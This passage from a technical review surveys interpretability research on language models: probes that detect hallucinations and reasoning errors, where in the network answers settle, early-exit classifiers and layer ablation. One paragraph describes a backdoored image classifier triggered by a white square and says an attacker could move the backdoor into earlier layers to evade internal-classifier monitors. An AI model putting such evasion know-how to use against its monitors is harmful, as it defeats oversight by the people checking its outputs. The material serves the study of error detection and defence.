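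Probes can also detect unsupported statements in text that the probed model did not write. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave an "observer" model a news article and a summary whose final sentence, written by a different model, either kept to the article or added an invented detail. A linear probe read the observer's state at the final full stop. With Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the probe's F1 score reached 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. These layers span 0.40 to 0.88 of the model's depth, almost the same band as Aiersilan's, though the model and the kind of error were different.

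F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors flagged, at a single threshold, so it is not comparable with AUROC. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a dataset with equal numbers of errors and non-errors. This baseline matters for the study's second dataset, ContraTales, which contains stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier fact (for example, a bald character goes for a haircut). The best layers of Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.70 on ContraTales, while those of Gemma-2-27B scored 0.84.

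The news results may also be inflated, because the same model wrote the faithful and the invented sentences under different instructions. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could pick up traces of those instructions. A simple measure of word overlap between article and summary alone reached an F1 of 0.78 on one of the news datasets. ContraTales is less open to this objection, and its lower scores are probably a better guide to how well the probe detects contradiction.

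More complicated statements seem to need slightly more processing. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B did best at layer 14 on simple statements and at layer 16 on statements joined by "and" or "or". The shift is small, but a later layer is what one would expect if the model has to evaluate the parts before the whole.

### Corrupted steps in a worked solution

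To study errors in a model's working, Goel and colleagues generated 500 word problems that take two to four steps to solve, and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The wrong value was one too high, came from the wrong operation, had the wrong unit, was ten times too large, or used the wrong percentage (such as 30% instead of 70%). The model then continued from the altered working. They used a probe to tell corrupted working from clean working, then tested whether its score also predicted whether the corruption would spoil the final answer.

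| Model | Best layer, last token | AUROC for detecting corruption | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 of 28 | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22 of 36 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, with extended reasoning | 19 of 36 | 0.989 | 0.50 |

Probe AUROC peaked in the middle of the network, but most of the gain came between layer 0 and layer 1, where it rose by 0.38–0.41, to about 0.9. The next ten to twenty layers added only the remaining 0.1.

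A jump this early is suspicious, since one layer is unlikely to be able to recompute a compound-interest problem. The problems came from 12 templates with numbers drawn from fixed lists, so a probe might learn which values usually appear in a correct solution. Goel and colleagues ran two controls. First, they held out whole problems, so that no version of a test problem appeared in training. This changed the best layer's AUROC by at most 0.003. Second, they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and held-out type, and each model's average was between 0.968 and 0.996. The probe detected even off-by-one errors, which look the most like correct values, at well above chance.

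The second control shows that the probe detects more than odd units or extra zeros. The probe could still be recognizing familiar correct values, because any type of error departs from those. Goel and colleagues also ran this control only at the best layer, so the signal at layer 1 may be cruder than the one at layer 15.

The last column of the table shows that a probe that detects corruption almost perfectly does not predict failure, which is the "gap" in the paper's title. This result is weaker than it looks because every history in the failure test contained an error, so a probe trained to detect errors had little to distinguish. A probe trained directly on failures might have done better. There were also few failures to predict, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems with clean histories and lost just 4 to 8 points with corrupted ones. Still, a designer who wants warnings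 of wrong final answers should not assume that a detector of wrong steps will provide them.

### Answers the model is still computing

In the experiments so far, the false claim was already in the text when the probe read it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for a mistake the model was about to make. They gave Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, sums such as "327+471=" and read its state at the equals sign. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the probes dealt with the first digit of the result. The dataset had 800 sums, and the model got half of them wrong.

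Sun and colleagues trained probes at each layer to predict the digit the model would write, the correct digit, and whether the two would match. The error detectors were near chance in the early layers. In the late layers, most were more than 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. The accuracy of the probes for the two digits rose in the same way.

The numbers to be added were readable much earlier. At layer 5, small neural-network probes recovered each of their six digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. Those digits determine the correct sum and, together with the model's weights, the model's answer. Layer 5 therefore contained everything needed to predict the mistake, much as in the exclusive-or example, but the probes could not work out the result from it. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the late probes read something the model has computed rather than doing the addition themselves.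 They also warn against concluding that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial and noisy information about it.

The same experiment shows how much a curve can depend on the probe. One linear probe treated the digit as a quantity that increases along a straight line, and it failed at every layer. The model appears to arrange the ten digits around a circle. A probe that projects the state onto a plane and reads off the angle,

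θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ/2π,

did about as well as a neural network with hundreds of hidden units. With only the first probe, a researcher would have concluded that the digit never becomes readable.

Sun and colleagues repeated the sweep on word problems that the model solved in written steps. The detectors' accuracy stayed at or near chance until about layer 15 (a depth fraction of 0.58), then rose to between 80% and 90%. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, so the late signal does not seem to depend on one form of prompt.

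In a counting task, a property of the input also became readable well before the error did. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested models on counting how many times a token was repeated. From layer 1 onward, a linear probe explained more than 99% of the variation in the correct count. In the three models that answered wrongly, the logit lens showed the wrong number settling only at 85% to 93% of the network's depth.

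Other mistakes are readable at earlier layers. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) studied LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a 32-layer model that answers questions about images. Probes could decode at layer 8 whether an object was in the image, and at layer 12 whether the model was hallucinating. These layers may be earlier because recognizing an object takes fewer steps than adding two numbers.

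A probe can sometimes predict a mistake before the model could have worked out the answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that the state at the last prompt token predicts whether the model's code will be correct, even after controlling for prompt length. The model is unlikely to have planned a whole program by then, so the probe more likely reads how hard the task is for the model. That is a useful warning, but it is a different signal from a detected bug.

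Such early warnings can be weak. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, had seven models answer 500 trivia questions and probed their states just before the answer and during its first few tokens. Even at the best layer and token, AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.73. A confidence score computed from output-token probabilities did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.752, against 0.671 for the probe. However, the probe can flag a likely error before the model has written anything.

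### Why the depths differ

The largest differences are explained by whether the error is already in the text or in an answer the model is still working out. Goel et al. and Sun et al. both studied arithmetic in small models. Probes could read a wrong number in the history at about 0.9 AUROC after one layer, but they couldn't read a wrong number the model was about to write until halfway through the network. The comparison is loose because the models, problems and probes all differ. A cleaner test would probe each layer of one model on one set of mistakes, before and after the model writes its answer.

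Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, complete that test by probing models' own answers after the models had finished writing them. The best layers were again intermediate ones. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) took claims from models' own generations, fed them back in as text, and found that probe performance peaked in the early-middle layers. The best depth for a probe therefore seems to depend on whether the claim is already in the text when the probe reads the state, and little on who wrote the claim.

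Whether the model wrote the answer may matter more for the probe's score. Aiersilan's linear probe for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.915 on supplied answers to TruthfulQA, while Roy and colleagues got 0.671 on the same model's own trivia answers. Some of this gap comes from other differences between the studies, including the benchmark, the token and the amount of training data. But supplied answers are also an unusually clean test, since each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. A model's own mistakes aren't paired with correct answers in this way, and some of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

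The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues describe a comparison by Orgad and colleagues (2025), who probed the last token of the prompt, the last generated token and the tokens that contain the exact answer. The exact-answer tokens gave the best results, but a working monitor can't easily use them because finding them requires either the correct answer or a second model.

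Wang and colleagues instead read the last token of the first sentence, where models usually state their answer. Average AUROC on five question-answering datasets rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral-7B. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, while Llama often kept writing up to the limit of 30 tokens. Asked whether two film directors shared a nationality, Llama began with "No", observed that both were American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". Its last token therefore belonged to a different answer from its first. The two models' layer curves also looked more alike after the change of token, so some of the apparent difference in depth between the models came from what they wrote after answering.

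Model size is a less convincing explanation. O'Neill and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report that the best layer is deeper in larger models, while Cho and colleagues report that it is shallower. Cho and colleagues' claim depends on three GPT-2 models, the smallest of the eleven tested, which all peaked at their final layer. The other eight show no such trend. The best relative depth was 0.56, 0.46 and 0.53 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and it rose from 0.61 to 0.75 between the two sizes of Qwen2. Unlike the other models, the GPT-2 models had no instruction tuning, and Cho and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from that of size with their data. The opposite claim may come partly from counting layers instead of measuring relative depth, because the larger Gemma models have more layers.

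Model family is a better predictor than size. These are the depth fractions at which linear probes on the last token scored highest, leaving out a synthetic benchmark on which many layers were perfect:

| Study | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | 0.41–0.53 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61–0.75 |
| Goel and colleagues | 0.39–0.47 | 0.53–0.64 |

In all three studies, every Qwen peak is deeper than every Llama peak. The studies used different errors, so the pattern probably reflects how the models process text, but none of the studies identifies the cause.

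### Why the best layer is often a weak finding

A difference between model families of nearly a fifth of the network's depth is worth reporting, but a single peak layer usually isn't, because probes score almost the same at nearby layers. On Aiersilan's synthetic benchmark of simple facts, the best block for Llama was 32 with a linear probe and 28 with a neural network, and both scored 1.00. Goel and colleagues report different best layers for the same model in two of their tables. These are layers 22 and 26 for Qwen2.5-3B, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.995, and layers 23 and 20 for Qwen3-4B, with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991.

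Llama-3.1-8B is a more extreme case. Goel and colleagues found that its best layer was 15 of 32 when they probed the last token (AUROC 0.993) and 31 when they averaged the states of all tokens (AUROC 0.997). A paper that reported only the best layer could thus have placed the signal in the middle of the network or at the very end, depending on the method, though the two AUROCs differ by only 0.004.

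Choosing the layer by its test score also inflates the chosen layer's score. Suppose a test set has 40 true and 40 false answers, about as many as Aiersilan's, and a probe's true AUROC is 0.91. By a standard approximation, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.034. If ten layers all had this true AUROC and their sampling errors were independent, the best of the ten would score 0.91 + 1.54 × 0.034, or 0.96, on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighboring layers hold similar states and are tested on the same items, so their errors are far from independent. But differences of one or two hundredths between layers could still easily be noise.

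Nested cross-validation avoids the problem. It divides the data into folds and, for each fold, chooses the layer using only the others, then scores that layer on the fold left out. Cho and colleagues compared this with their ordinary procedure, and the results differed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and by 0.026, in the opposite direction, for GPT-2-Large. The bias is negligible, as they say, for the claim that correctness is decodable at all, but 0.026 is larger than most of the gaps between layers on a plateau.

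The exact layer matters so little that a designer can often use the same one for every dataset. Aiersilan estimates that fixing one layer per model (about 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with choosing the best layer for each dataset.

However, layers with equal scores are not always interchangeable. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement as truer than every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. An early probe may have learned, for instance, whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". The original sweep could not reveal this difference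 because its test data contained no negations. The peak of a layer-by-layer score curve therefore does not show how middle and final layers compare on unfamiliar data.

### Choosing a layer automatically

Wang and colleagues asked whether a property of the hidden states could identify a good layer without testing every layer. They derived one or more rules for picking a layer from each of four hypotheses about why intermediate layers work well. They trained neural-network probes on up to 9,000 examples per dataset and used large, separate test sets, so the selection problem just described does not affect their results. The table gives the average AUROC at the layer each rule picked, with the probe applied to the last generated token.

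| Hypothesis: a good layer has | Rule for picking it | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, varied content | Highest effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Features suited to the task | Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Features suited to the task | Largest relative gradient | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
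| Features suited to the task | Most consistent gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Compressed content | Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| High information capacity | Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| High information capacity | First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

Effective rank measures how evenly the states spread across directions. Curvature is the average angle by which the path of states turns from one token to the next. The two gradient rules measure how strongly and how consistently the examples push the probe's weights during training. Every older rule except validation loss fell well behind on at least one model's question-answering datasets.

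The rule that Wang and colleagues propose, in the last row, uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the states really vary. To estimate it, they take each example's state and divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbor by the distance to its nearest. If the data have dimension d, the share of examples whose ratio exceeds x is

P(ratio > x) = x^(−d).

On a line (d = 1), half of all points have a second-nearest neighbor more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with about one in a thousand points in ten dimensions. If P is the fraction of points whose ratio of these two distances exceeds x, then −log P = d·log x, so d is the slope of a straight line fitted to the observed ratios.

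Intrinsic dimension usually peaks once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the detailed wording that the model needs to choose its next token. Their rule therefore favors the first peak over the highest. It scans from the shallowest layer and skips any peak that the curve exceeds within the next few layers, seven in most of the models. If it skips every peak, it uses the shallowest one.

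The rule works, but on questions it has only a small advantage over the obvious alternative, which is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. On Llama, the new rule reached an AUROC of 0.7253, against 0.7250 for the alternative. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the alternative did better, at 0.711 against 0.706. The new rule had a clearer advantage on Mistral's summaries, at 0.771 against 0.712, but validation loss is an imperfect comparison there because it penalizes overconfident probabilities, which don't affect AUROC. Wang and colleagues did not test the rule against choosing the layer with the highest validation AUROC or using a fixed middle layer. The second omission matters because a fixed middle layer needs the least compute, although, as Dimofte and colleagues point out, it ignores which signal the probe is meant to find.

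The saving in computation is also modest. Computing intrinsic dimension for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B took about 10 seconds per dataset, while training and validating a probe at every layer took about 30 seconds. The designer still needs labeled errors to train a probe at the layer the rule selects.

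## What early-exit networks show about when an answer is settled

The probes in the previous section predict whether an answer is wrong. An early-exit network also has classifiers at its intermediate layers, but they predict the answer itself, so that the network can save computation by stopping as soon as one of them is confident. Their predictions also show which answer is leading at each layer. Researchers have used these predictions to study how often later layers replace a right answer with a wrong one, and whether answers that settle late are more likely to be wrong.

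### How an early exit works

Suppose the classifier at layer l gives each possible answer k a probability p(l, k). The usual confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, and the network returns its top answer at the first layer where

max_k p(l, k) ≥ λ.

The designer chooses the threshold λ. With a high threshold, few inputs exit early and almost every answer matches the full network's. Lowering the threshold saves more computation but changes more answers.

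The rule works with two kinds of network. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies it to ordinary language models on classification tasks, using the output matrix at each layer and keeping only the scores of the allowed labels. This is effectively a logit lens with a stopping rule, and the model's training did not prepare its middle layers for it. Other networks are trained with the exits in place. Their training penalizes wrong answers at every exit, which pushes the middle layers to hold an answer in a readable form.

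In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) built two kinds of early-exit network from the same image classifiers. For one, they froze a finished network and trained only the added classifiers. For the other, they trained everything together. The original ResNet-56 was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When early exits had to cut the average computation to a quarter, accuracy was 57.6% for the frozen version and 76.2% for the jointly trained one. The depth at which an answer becomes usable therefore depends partly on how the network is trained.

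### Right answers that the final layer lost

Kaya and colleagues placed six classifiers in each of four convolutional networks to follow predictions through the layers, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Their main case was a frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The final layer was right on 59% of test images. On another 16%, the final layer was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. Kaya and colleagues call this destructive overthinking, and it accounts for 39% of this network's errors and up to half of the errors in the other networks they tested.

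The count relies on hindsight, because six extra guesses will include some right ones by luck and the network has no way to pick them out. Later layers also corrected more answers than they spoiled. The first internal classifier was right on only 24% of the images, including 3% that the final layer got wrong, so both were right on 21%. The final layer was right on 59%, so it was right where the first classifier had been wrong on 38% of the images, nearly two thirds of its right answers. A monitor that flagged every disagreement between the first and last classifiers would flag all of those right answers.

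Kaya and colleagues instead measured the total disagreement. Their confusion score adds up the distances between the final distribution and each internal one,

confusion = Σ_i Σ_k |p(final, k) − p(i, k)|,

which they then rescaled using the mean and standard deviation on training images. On test images, it averaged −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. The network's final confidence averaged 0.93 and 0.71. Of the 4,135 errors, 5.5% had less confusion than the average right answer, while 24% had more confidence than the average right answer.

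These figures favor the confusion score, but they count only missed errors. Confidence scores tend to cluster near 1, so a cutoff at their average may flag fewer right answers than a cutoff at the average confusion score, and would then tend to miss more wrong ones. An AUROC for each score would have made the comparison fair.

The disagreement was clearest when an attacker had tampered with the network. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model. It labeled 98% of images with a small white square in one corner "dog". On these images, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. Exiting at a confidence of 0.8 restored accuracy to 84%. This attack predates the defense, though, and an attacker who expected internal classifiers might train the false label into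 earlier layers.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured the layer at which the answer settles for each image. At every layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states and took a vote among their classes. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. Prediction depth can be computed without knowing the image's true class, so it is available for new images too.

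On four image datasets, answers that settled in earlier layers (a lower "prediction depth") were more often right. When Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random subsets of the data, the networks also agreed more often on images with a lower prediction depth. Late settling is thus a warning sign, but the output already provides some of the same information. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, prediction depth correlated at −0.70 with the gap between the final layer's two highest scores.

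A network can settle on a wrong answer in its early layers. For example, it may classify a bird in flight against a blue sky as an airplane from the first layers to the last, and its answers for such images are stable and nearly always wrong. For other images, the early layers favor the true class and later layers switch to a wrong one. Among the 100 clearest of these cases, a vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network. A monitor could not use this directly, because Baldock and colleagues needed the true labels to identify these cases. They compared each image's prediction depth with its depth when the image and its true label were in the training set.

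### Exits for individual tokens

A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so it can exit at a different layer each time. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, built this into a version of T5 with eight decoder layers, the layers that generate the output. They trained it on an average of all the layers' prediction losses, weighted in proportion to layer number. They then tested an oracle, a rule that is given the final prediction in advance and exits at the first layer with the same top token. The oracle used 1.53 layers per token to summarize news articles, with almost no loss of quality. A rule based on the gap between the two highest probabilities, which doesn't require the final prediction, used 2.6 to 5.7 layers, depending on how far Schuster and colleagues let the summaries differ from the full model's. These results measure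 agreement with the full model, not accuracy, so a token that settles at layer 1 can still be wrong.

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) studied early exits in models that were not trained for them. Kaplan froze each model and trained a matrix, much like a tuned lens, for each exit layer. An early token counted as acceptable if it was one of the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. At layer 12 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the output matrix alone produced an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 61% to 78% for the trained matrix. By this measure, much of what looks like an unsettled answer is an answer in a format that the output matrix alone does not decode.

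The share of tokens that settle by half depth also varies with the type of text. Kaplan set a separate threshold for each type so that 90% of the tokens that exited early were acceptable. With those thresholds, the share of tokens that could exit a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at half depth was 96% in arithmetic word problems, 22% in English explanations and 8% in Chinese explanations of the same topics.

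The acceptance rate for arithmetic is misleading, however. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved all 60 test problems when it ran in full, but only 12 with exits at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, even though its acceptance rate was 87%. When asked for the mileage of a car that goes 75 miles on 5 gallons, the model with exits wrote a plausible opening sentence and then "Miles: 1000". A solution has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them carry the answer. An average over all tokens mostly reflects the connecting words, so it is a poor measure of when the answer settles.

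### A test on recent models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked whether recent models still leave room for early exits without special training. Their adaptability score combines the share of layers that an exit at layer l would skip, w(l) = (L − l)/L, with the similarity between that layer's token scores and the final ones. They measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores and map it onto a scale from 0 to 1. If s(l) is the result, then

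A(l) = s(l)^α · w(l)^(1−α),

and the model's score is the average of A(l) over all layers before the last. The weight α sets the balance between similarity and speed.

The scale is narrower than it looks. With equal weights (α = 0.5) and the mapping s = (cosine + 1)/2, a model whose intermediate scores were unrelated to its final ones would get about 0.47, and a model whose layers all matched the last would get 0.67.

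Wei and colleagues also ran an oracle experiment. For each token, they ran the whole model, applied the output matrix at every layer, and took the token from the first layer whose scores had a similarity of at least δ to the final scores. They then looked for the δ that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. Skipped layers are given as a percentage of the total, so 0.18 means 0.18%.

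| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped (%) | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped (%) | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69 | 21% → 17% | 2.13 | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18 | 37% → 33% | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32 | 85% → 82% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0.00 | 53% → 53% | 0.00 | 0.36 |
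| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10 | 54% → 51% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26 | 61% → 57% | 4.48 | 0.59 |

On MMLU, Llama2-7B could skip about 1.5 of its 32 layers per token, while Llama3-8B could skip about one layer every 17 tokens. Even the best result in the table, 7.26%, would hardly justify the added complexity of early exit.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, so a difference of a few points reflects only a few questions. Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is about what random guessing among four options would give, which suggests a problem with the prompts or with how the software extracted answers. The oracle that Wei and colleagues describe as an upper bound is also not the best possible. Schuster and colleagues' rule, which exits when the top token already matches the full model's, would reproduce the full model's text exactly in this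 setup and could still skip layers.

The evidence for a general decline in adaptability scores across model generations, the trend in the paper's title, is mixed. Llama's score fell from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.44 for a Llama 3.3 model, but Qwen's rose from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, scored highest of all.

### Why answers appear to settle later

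Wei and colleagues attribute late settling to better training, which leaves fewer redundant layers. They examined saved versions of Pythia-12B from throughout training. Early in training, each layer's similarity to the final layer rose steadily with depth. By the end, similarity stayed low through the middle layers and rose only near the output.

A change of format could produce the same curve. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read intermediate states with the model's own remaining layers, but limited how many times information could still pass between tokens. At each position, they counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the output, already gave the model's top token.

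| Reader | SmolLM3-3B, layers settled | OLMo3-7B, layers settled |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3% | 11% |
| Jacobian lens | 9% | 9% |
| Remaining layers, no further exchange between tokens | 58% | 58% |
| Remaining layers, one round of exchange | 82% | 81% |
| Remaining layers, two rounds of exchange | 89% | 90% |

If the exchange had no limit, the reader would be the model itself, and every layer would count as settled. These percentages therefore depend on how much of the remaining computation the reader does. A middle layer's state, together with the states of earlier tokens, usually determines the next token long before the output matrix can decode it.

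Gu and colleagues also followed both models through training. The logit lens's average divergence from the final prediction grew from 2.3 to 5.7 nats in OLMo3 and from 4.8 to 29.1 in SmolLM3 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the finished models, the reader with one round of exchange diverged from the final prediction by only about 0.15 nats. Training had moved the middle layers away from the output format, which probably explains part of what Wei and colleagues saw in Pythia.

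By the same kind of measurement, adaptability mostly rose with size within the Qwen3, Llama3 and Llama4 families, perhaps because larger models have more layers to spare. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B aligned with its final scores at a later layer than the base model did, which Wei and colleagues expected because instruction tuning adjusts the final output directly. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. It offered less room for early exits than the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and Wei and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models reach their final predictions in deeper layers. But GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so one pair of Qwen models is weak evidence for a general rule.

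### What disagreement can tell a monitor

Any monitor that compares early and late predictions works less well when answers settle late. If predictions are unreadable until just before the output, the early ones disagree with the final answer whether that answer is right or wrong. A trained reader reduces this problem, but Kaplan's thresholds ranged from 0.30 for arithmetic to 0.98 for Chinese, so a cutoff that suits one kind of text may fail on another.

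Comparing layers also misses errors present from the start. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced wrong answers in 73 audio clips and found that most had formed in the early layers and passed through the rest unchanged.

When the answer does change late, the direction of the change matters. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested models on questions about images. An exit at about layer 18 was as accurate overall as the full network on the 90% of items where the exit was most confident. But when an image contradicted the answer a model would normally give, the middle layers' answers matched the image more often than the final answer did. A monitor could use such a shift, as it could use the overturned answers in Halawi and colleagues' experiment, but only if it had information that the image was the better guide.

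In long reasoning, late settling can be a good sign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used the logit lens to count the tokens whose prediction came close to the final one only in the last 15% of layers. Across eight model variants and four mathematics and science benchmarks, responses with a higher share of such tokens were more often right, with an average correlation of 0.69. Each of the 32 correlations was calculated from only five groups of responses, and two were negative. The result need not contradict Baldock and colleagues, who measured one decision per image. Words such as "and" settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late, so a high share may only mean that a response contains more calculation and less padding.

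A detector can learn the direction from labeled errors instead of assuming it. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) does this for models that describe images. It trains a classifier on the token's negative log probability at every layer and the divergence of each earlier layer from the final layer.

None of this sets a minimum depth for a probe, because an error signal can be readable before the answer is fixed, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showed. Kaplan found a weak signal of this kind in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a linear classifier on the half-depth state predicted whether an early token would be acceptable with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75. The trained readout's confidence was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, so the provisional answer was more informative here than a linear reading of the state behind it.

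## What removing or altering layers shows about which signals the model uses

Lenses, probes and early exits mostly read hidden states without changing them, so they cannot show which signals the model uses. Researchers have to change something inside the network and see how that affects the answer. Most such experiments study ordinary predictions, but a few recent ones study errors.

### Ways to intervene

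| Intervention | What researchers do | What a changed output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Set h(l+1) = h(l), so that the layer adds nothing | The output depends on what the layer writes |
| Swapping | Run two neighboring layers in reverse order | The order of the two layers matters |
| Mean replacement | Replace a component's output with its average over many texts | The output depends on how the component responds to this input |
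| Patching | Copy a component's output from a run on another prompt | The component carries a difference between the prompts that affects the answer |
| Steering | Add a chosen vector to the state | Later layers respond to that direction |

Patching takes three runs, as Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Validation Gap*. Researchers first run a "clean" prompt that produces the behavior they want to study, and save the output of the component they are testing. They then run a "corrupted" prompt, which differs in some detail and leads to a different answer. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run with the saved output in place of the component's own, and measure how far the answer moves toward the clean one.

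Skipping a layer tests whether the layer is necessary for the model's answer, while steering tests whether a change at that layer is enough to alter the answer. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two layers each add 1 to a doubt score, and the model writes "I'm not sure" whenever the score is at least 1. Skipping either layer changes nothing, although both contribute to the decision. Adding 1 to the score in a confident run, where it is 0, makes the model write "I'm not sure". In real networks, later components can also partly make up for a missing one. So if skipping a layer has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the layer does nothing.

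A large effect can also mislead, because the replacement value can do harm of its own. Li and Janson call this harm "spoofing" and chose their constants to reduce it. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the rest of the state. They compared replacements in GPT-2-small on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the median component, their best constant did 11.1% as much damage as a zero, 17.7% as much as a value from another random text, and 33.0% as much as the mean. None of these replacements carries any information about the input, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. By this measure, spoofing causes nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

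### How much of the network the output needs

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped each layer and swapped each pair of adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers held up better. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one. Removing the first layer ruined performance, and the models spread their probability thinly over many tokens. Skipping a layer amounts to zeroing its output, so these figures probably overstate how much information the average layer contributes.

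From these and other results, Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The earliest layers join neighboring tokens into words and names. Layers up to about the midpoint build features of the context. Probes can read these features, but they barely move the logit lens toward the final prediction. Later layers turn the features into candidate tokens, and so many neurons contribute that removing a few seldom matters. The last layers mostly suppress candidates. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of depth. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. That matters for error detection because a few tokens can contain the whole answer, as in Kaplan's arithmetic example.

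Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. They looked for the block that turns the state least, using the angular distance

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity of the states before and after the block),

which is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if the two states are perpendicular. The best candidates lay deep in the network but excluded the final layer. After cutting a block, they usually fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the join. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Beyond that point it fell abruptly to the level of guessing.

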